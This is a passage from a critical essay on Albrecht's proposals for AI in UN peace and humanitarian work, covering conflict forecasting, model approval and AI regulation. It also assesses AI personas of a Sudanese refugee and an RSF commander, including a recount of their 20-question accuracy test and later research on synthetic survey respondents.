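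He supports this with a critique of longtermism, the view that humanity's distant future should be a leading moral concern, though he concedes that much of the criticism may distort the idea. Forecasts of militia attacks over three years have little to do with that debate. Doing nothing also harms particular people, including those who die in an attack the UN could have prevented. The temporal gap is a good reason to prefer cheap, easily reversed responses, but hardly a reason to ignore forecasts.

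Albrecht's "uncertainty gap" is less convincing. He argues that predictive models treat human actions as the effects of outside causes and so leave little room for choice. But ViEWS produces probabilities, and a forecaster can put the chance of an attack at 30% without believing that anything forces the attackers to act. Håvard Hegre, who leads the ViEWS team, calls its forecasts best estimates and says that diplomacy can change the outcome. The greater danger is that an official who sees a dark red square on a map will forget that it stands for a probability, which is the automation bias Albrecht had already described.

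### Who would approve a forecast

Albrecht proposes approving forecasting models much as regulators approve medical innovations. The UN would test them in a controlled setting before peacekeepers used them widely. The International Peace Institute (2023) found that the UN's Department of Peace Operations too often works in the opposite order, introducing a tool first and then working out how it could help protect civilians.

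Albrecht suggests the UN's Futures Lab, DPPA or the Department of Peace Operations as possible places for the trials. The last two would also be among the main users. Drug regulation is strong largely because the agency that approves a drug is separate from the company that wants to sell it. An office that has spent two years and most of its innovation budget on a model would find it hard to reject. A separate panel with access to the code and the power to refuse the model would be more credible, but Albrecht does not propose one.

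He also doesn't define the test. He says that a precautionary approach should reduce privacy harms, include different cultures and political views, and answer citizens' questions about the three gaps. These aims are sensible, but an examiner could not use them to decide which models pass. A practical first test would be to run the model for a year without acting on its forecasts, then compare them with events and with a simple guess that the year would resemble the previous one. Outsiders can already test ViEWS this way because it publishes its forecasts. The Kenyan model would be harder for outsiders to test, because the owners of the software that scored the tweets had asked to remain anonymous.

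A silent trial measures accuracy but not harm, because harm comes from what people do with a forecast. Measuring harm would mean acting on forecasts in some districts and not in others. That might be acceptable for early food aid but much harder to justify for armed patrols. Wars also change faster than human bodies, so a conflict model that passed its trial in 2024 might be useless by 2026.

Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of UN University, addresses this last problem in the university's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* (March 2026). He wants models monitored continuously, since one that worked in one period or region may fail in another. He also asks who built a model, what data and assumptions it uses, and how well it has performed over time. An approving body could put those questions on a form, though Marwala doesn't say who that body should be either. The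 FAO scheme would be a good first case because its purpose is clear and its designers are still working out the rules.

### Rules for governments' own AI

Albrecht hoped his paper would inform the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact there, but it did not include the specific duty of transparency about government systems that he wanted. In his March 2025 article for The Global Observatory, he calls for rules requiring governments to tell citizens when an automated system is making decisions about them, explain how it works and give them a way to correct its errors. Some existing efforts are voluntary. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, for example, has no enforcement mechanism, but Albrecht thinks critics can still hold agencies to what they signed.

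His complaint fits the compact better than it fits international law as a whole. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature on September 5, 2024, less than three weeks before the summit. The treaty applies first of all to public authorities and companies acting for them, and gives each country more freedom over how to deal with other companies. This emphasis is nearly the opposite of the neglect Albrecht describes. His article mentions an earlier Council of Europe committee on AI, but not the treaty.

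The treaty requires countries to assess the risks of AI systems and to provide remedies when those systems violate human rights. But it binds only countries that ratify it, does not require them to apply it to national security activities, and excludes national defense. A government could therefore ratify the treaty and still exempt some of the surveillance that most worries Albrecht.

The EU's AI Act is more detailed. Its high-risk category includes many systems that public authorities use in policing, migration and decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim welfare benefits. Public bodies must assess how such a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and register their use of it. The public cannot see registrations by police and border agencies. The act does not cover military and national security uses. High-risk systems that public authorities already had before the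 new duties began must comply by August 2030.

The fraud score that threatened Rosa's payments would probably count as high-risk under these rules. The act might not cover Robodebt, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Laws that apply only to AI will therefore leave out some of the political machines that worry Albrecht.

At the global level, his criticism still largely holds in late 2026. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses research without prescribing policy, and the dialogue gives governments and others a place to talk. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a welfare agency's software or order a police force to stop using a tool.

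The UN has ethical principles for its use of AI, and DPPA trains political officers to follow them when using generative tools. But the UN is not a party to the Council of Europe's treaty, and the EU's AI Act does not govern a peacekeeping mission in the Congo. UN missions also generally have immunity from national courts, so if a merged label in SAGE brought a village under suspicion, its residents would have to complain to the UN itself.

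## AI personas of refugees and combatants, and what the tests showed

International forums often discuss people in war zones but seldom hear from them. Albrecht (2025), in *AI Agents in Global Governance*, calls this a "perspective deficit", which he says also affects the very young and the very old. He argues that AI agents could reduce it by answering as members of these groups would. He suggests using them to assess needs quickly where a survey would be slow or dangerous, to give negotiators practice partners, and to simulate talks between hostile groups.

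A persona is an AI character built to answer as a typical member of a group would. Software that tracks opinion online can only measure views people have already posted, whereas a persona can also answer questions nobody has asked the group, such as whether families would accept cash instead of food. This is the main attraction of personas, but it also makes them hard to check, because there may be no real answer to compare with the persona's.

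Albrecht experimented with two AI personas, which he describes in a working paper for UN University, *Does the United Nations need agents?* (2025). Ask Amina simulates a middle-aged Sudanese woman in Metche, a refugee camp in eastern Chad. Ask Abdalla simulates a young commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group whose war with the Sudanese army drove many people into such camps. The project grew out of a class Albrecht taught on AI for conflict prevention, according to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025).

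### How the personas work

An AI agent, which Albrecht calls an "anthropologist agent", first gathered documents for each persona. A supplier named Novapersonas provided the software. The agent collected several dozen surveys, reports and articles by UN agencies, think tanks and charities, and a similar number of cultural items, including literature, folklore, religious texts, local news, social media posts and discussions among emigrants.

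When a user asks Amina whether it is safe to leave the camp, the system searches this collection for the most relevant passages. It sends them, with a short description of the character, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini, which writes a reply in the first person. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. A video service called HeyGen provides the character's face and voice. Visitors to the project's website could talk to either persona for three minutes.

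The "Anthropologist" agent only collects what people have published, so its name overstates what it does. Albrecht concedes that few people in Darfur can publish anything online, partly because fighters destroyed the telephone network. He expects material from nearby towns and from emigrants to make up for this. A woman in Metche without a phone is therefore represented through material from people who have phones. The paper describes no interviews with camp residents, although Albrecht's earlier conflict-prediction work used fieldwork to correct its models.

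### Sixteen out of twenty

Albrecht tested Amina with 20 questions from four documents that were not in its collection. Two were 2021 surveys of refugees in Chad, on nutrition and food aid. The others were a 2024 survey by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, of new arrivals at two border crossings, and a 2025 article by the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid group. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among real refugees. For example, 58% had borrowed money at some point, so the correct answer to whether they had done so was yes.

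Amina got 16 right, or 80%. The paper doesn't break the score down by source, but its appendix gives every question and answer, so a reader can count:

| Source of the questions | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition survey, 2021 | 4 | 2 |
| Food aid survey, 2021 | 3 | 2 |
| UNHCR survey of new arrivals, 2024 | 5 | 4 |
| Norwegian Refugee Council article, 2025 | 8 | 8 |

By the same count, 12 of the questions called for a yes or a no, and most people answered yes to 10 of them. A program that always answered yes would have scored 10 out of 12, while Amina scored 8. Amina missed both questions to which most people answered no, which were whether the respondent had any education and whether her children had been in school in Sudan in 2023. On the other two she missed, Amina said she didn't know whether she had anemia or had been vaccinated against measles. The anemia question was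 harsh, since nutrition surveys detect the condition with a blood test and many real refugees wouldn't know either.

Amina answered all eight remaining questions correctly, but some of the marking was loose. When asked which of four dangers it had met while fleeing, Amina named three and was marked correct. It was also asked to name the biggest challenge facing children in the camp. The paper's evidence for the correct answer, education, is that 83% of children had no access to school, which doesn't show that refugees thought this worse than hunger or illness.

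Several questions also overlap, with two about whether most refugees are women and children and three about reliance on food aid. When first asked about women and children, Amina replied that they made up "nearly 90 per cent" of the refugees. This is the figure in the Norwegian article, and a mother would be unlikely to describe her neighbors that way. The model may have taken the statistic from another document in the collection or from its training data, which OpenAI does not fully disclose. Albrecht acknowledges the possible influence of training data as a limitation.

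The two 2021 surveys predate the war that the Amina character fled, so they describe people who had arrived in Chad earlier. Three of Amina's four misses came from these surveys and may partly reflect a change in the refugee population rather than flaws in the persona.

If the 20 questions were independent, a score of 16 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92% for the true accuracy. Some questions overlap, so the real uncertainty is larger. Albrecht calls the experiment preliminary, warns that the personas may answer differently when asked again, and advises caution. In his executive summary, however, he suggests more boldly that such personas "can be accurate in representing real person voices". He didn't put the same questions to the language model without the document collection, so the test cannot show whether the anthropologist agent helped.

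### How 80% accuracy can reverse a result

Even with a perfect score, a single persona would have left out people whose answers differ from the majority's. If 58% of refugees have borrowed money, Amina answers yes, which leaves out the 42% who have not. In a camp where 96.4% of people have had the measles vaccine, a vaccination team needs to find the few who haven't. The obvious remedy is to build many different personas and compare each with a real person, but a good average score can still mislead.

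Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people support a policy and 600 oppose it. Their personas answer correctly for 380 of the supporters (95%) and 420 of the opponents (70%), so their overall accuracy is 80%, the same as Amina's. But they count 180 opponents as supporters and only 20 supporters as opponents. Reported support is therefore 56%, and a policy that most people oppose appears to have majority support. If the personas had instead misjudged 100 people on each side, their accuracy would still be 80%, but reported support would be 40%, which is correct. Anyone using the result therefore needs to know how many errors the personas make in each direction.

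Albrecht's paper cites conflicting early research. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) found that carefully prompted models could reproduce the political attitudes of particular groups, while Julien Boelaert and colleagues (2024) found that the models' answers varied too little and matched particular groups poorly. Later work has mostly supported the critics. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares 14,000 synthetic respondents, each based on one participant in the European Social Survey, with the real participants on 15 attitude questions. The traits used to build the personas explained about 19% of the variation in people's answers. In the synthetic answers, the variation explained by those traits equalled 47% of the total variation in people's answers with GPT-5-mini and 62% with Gemini.

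The models therefore exaggerated how far a person's background determines their opinions. A real devout farmer may hold several views that nobody would guess, but a persona of one answers too much like the stereotype. The researchers conclude that their results do not support using synthetic respondents to stand in for individuals or to study differences within a group.

On one question in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a study covering 12 countries, GPT-4o gave every simulated person in a country the same answer. Real people's answers differed substantially, but GPT-4o was still right 79% of the time.

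Toubia (2025) also reports that AI "digital twins" of real people did worse on politics than on social and personality questions, and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Few refugees in Metche fit that description, since 77% of the women in the 2021 food aid survey had no education. Pew Research Center has experimented with the method but doesn't use it in its reporting. It says AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

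More detailed personas help. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) gave models long life stories instead of short lists of traits, and the resulting opinions came closer to those in real American surveys. But Americans answer many surveys and write a lot online, and there is much less material about refugees in eastern Chad.

The UN is now running a more demanding test than Albrecht's. *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?*, by MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues, describes SimulacraBench, a competition that UNHCR, UNICEF, the World Bank and others launched in August 2026. Teams submit models that predict answers to four surveys covering tens of thousands of people in 15 countries. Unlike Amina's test, the competition uses answers that have never been public, so the models can't have memorized them, and its scoring rewards accurate estimates of uncertainty. Answers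 that a model rates as 70% likely should be right about 70% of the time.

### Rehearsing with Abdalla

Albrecht judged Abdalla from a short transcript, and nobody compared the persona with a real commander. In the transcript, a negotiator asks for safe passage for food convoys to El Fasher, a city in Darfur. Abdalla asks for route plans and calls military escorts essential, but in his next reply he welcomes monitoring by community representatives "without military involvement". When the negotiator raises reports that Abdalla's men harass civilians at checkpoints, he says that guarantees on humanitarian principles must be upheld and proposes inspection teams with neutral observers.

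Albrecht sees tactical pragmatism in this and says the exchange revealed possible openings for aid. But Abdalla never threatens, lies, demands money or walks out, and he talks much like an aid official. The real RSF was besieging El Fasher at the time and took the city in October 2025, amid reports of mass killings. A particular officer might have been more accommodating than the RSF as a whole, but a negotiator who had practiced only on Abdalla would be poorly prepared for a more hostile officer.

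Albrecht also had the two personas discuss what would improve life in the region. They agreed on food, clean water, health care and schooling, though Amina added that the commander should act on his words. Albrecht calls the agreement surprising, but it is less so given that the same kind of language model wrote both parts. Most people in Metche are Masalit, an ethnic group that Human Rights Watch says the RSF and its allies drove out of West Darfur in a campaign of ethnic cleansing. Agreement between two chatbots is very weak evidence of what the Masalit and the RSF would accept from each other.

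Albrecht's best defense of Abdalla is that negotiators already rehearse with colleagues who play the commander, often without knowing much about the conflict, and a persona only has to improve on that. Researchers could test whether it does by taking records of past negotiations, hiding how they ended, and asking experienced mediators whether the persona or the colleague came closer to what the real commander did.

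### "Very capable of speaking for themselves"

Albrecht presented the personas at a UN University workshop in May 2025 and reported the reaction in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025). One participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of them can tell their own stories. Others said refugees are "very capable of speaking for themselves in real life", and feared the personas would play down suffering or put more distance between officials and the people they serve. But participants saw some promise in using personas to help aid workers notice their biases before meeting refugees.

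Matthew Gault of 404 Media was also skeptical. In *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, published in July 2025, he described a conversation in which Amina said, "I'm hanging in there, yeah." He found the personas "generic and stilted", as if they had learned from UN reports and not from refugees. Albrecht told Gault that he was not proposing the personas as solutions for the UN and was "just playing around with the concept".

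That reply applies better to the workshop than to the paper, which calls personas "a potential game changer" and says they could replace older methods in some high-risk situations. Albrecht's stronger argument is that persona data may be better than none where a survey is impossible. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, for example, face-to-face interviews were dangerous and aid workers knew too little about local attitudes to medicine. He adds that ordinary surveys are also flawed, since refugees may tell an aid worker whatever seems likely to bring help, and untrained interpreters distort answers.

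But knowing that information is missing can be safer than trusting a guess. MacLennan and colleagues warn that a wrong model "launders a bad guess into an official-looking number" and may send help to the wrong place. Places where surveys are impossible are also likely to have the fewest documents to build a persona from. Metche was not such a place, and UNHCR had questioned people at the border in the middle of the war. Where good reports exist, a search tool that quotes them would give aid workers the same information without presenting it through an invented woman.

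The same problem affects Albrecht's suggestion that agencies use surveys of AI personas in crisis forecasts. UNHCR once used a system called Project Jetson to predict displacement in Somalia, and Albrecht proposes asking personas of people about to flee where they would go. Their answers would be guesses drawn from existing data, so a forecaster who treated them as new observations would count the same evidence twice.

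His most important concession is that refugee-led organizations from Darfur should have the power to approve or change a persona like Amina, not merely comment on it, and that communities must be able to opt out. The paper doesn't report that any such group reviewed Amina before the website opened. If one had, it could have pointed out that most women in the camps had never been to school. But the rule would work badly for Abdalla, because an armed group with a veto over its persona would probably make it more flattering and less useful to negotiators.

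The workshop participants wanted more than control. Albrecht writes that participation is a right, not just a way to collect opinions, and that personas should therefore add to it without replacing it. This limit will be hard to maintain when budgets are falling and surveying personas costs a fraction of surveying real people.

### From personas to Dublr.ai

Albrecht's company, Dublr.ai, makes synthetic samples of whole populations instead of single personas. In the mid-2026 interview with the Ralph Bunche Institute, he said the company draws on academic research, demographic data and opinion polls. It offers the results to community organizers, charities, humanitarian organizations, and local and state governments. He called it a first version of the infrastructure for the Third House.

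In the book, each citizen directs their own proxy, whereas Dublr infers a whole group's views from data about it. Rosa, the cleaner threatened by the fraud score, could tell her own digital citizen that it had misunderstood her, but she would have no respondent of her own to correct in a synthetic sample of welfare claimants. Dublr consults community representatives, but it is unclear who chooses them and whether they know what Rosa thinks. In the same interview, Albrecht called it "problematic" that some researchers have stopped asking real people and build agents from existing data instead. His own company's samples carry the same risk, which is presumably why he emphasizes the consultation so much.

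Albrecht said that Dublr has a method for checking that its samples are as accurate as possible, but he gave no figures and didn't describe the method. He accepts that no sample will match a population exactly, because people keep having new ideas. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that synthetic respondents need explicit validation before anyone relies on them, and a method that predicts party preference well may fail to predict whether refugees will go home.

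Simile, a start-up that works with the polling firm Gallup, puts its accuracy at 85% to 99%, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). As the example of the 1,000 people shows, such a figure means little unless readers also know the direction of the errors and the score that a trivial rule would get. Given his commercial interest, Albrecht could answer doubts by publishing both for each group that Dublr simulates, or by entering SimulacraBench.

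On the Carnegie Council panel in April 2026, Albrecht worried that people who rely on AI will come to think alike and share the same biases. He said the beauty of opinions is that they are "different, sloppy, and messy", which is the quality synthetic respondents have so far been worst at reproducing. His fellow panelist Alexis Crews described a different use of AI in Chile, where more than 500 people gave their views on pensions and health care and software helped to summarize them. This approach costs more than using synthetic respondents, but the opinions come from real people.

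Albrecht ended the Carnegie Council discussion by suggesting a language model with a "community in the loop", an idea he said he had come up with on the way there. Everyone in a community would spend about five minutes telling the model their political views, and it would then make urgent decisions that could not wait for a human. This would restore some of the personal input that Dublr's samples lack. But a model that must give one answer for a divided community will often have to give the majority's view or make up a compromise, and Albrecht didn't say which it should do.

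He was also less cautious on the panel than in his UN work, which favored small pilots and precaution. He said that people unleash a technology and see what happens, and that "we pollute the rivers and then clean them up later" by creating an institution. He was describing how societies behave and giving a reason to demand new institutions, but refugees have less power than most people to demand that the harm be repaired.
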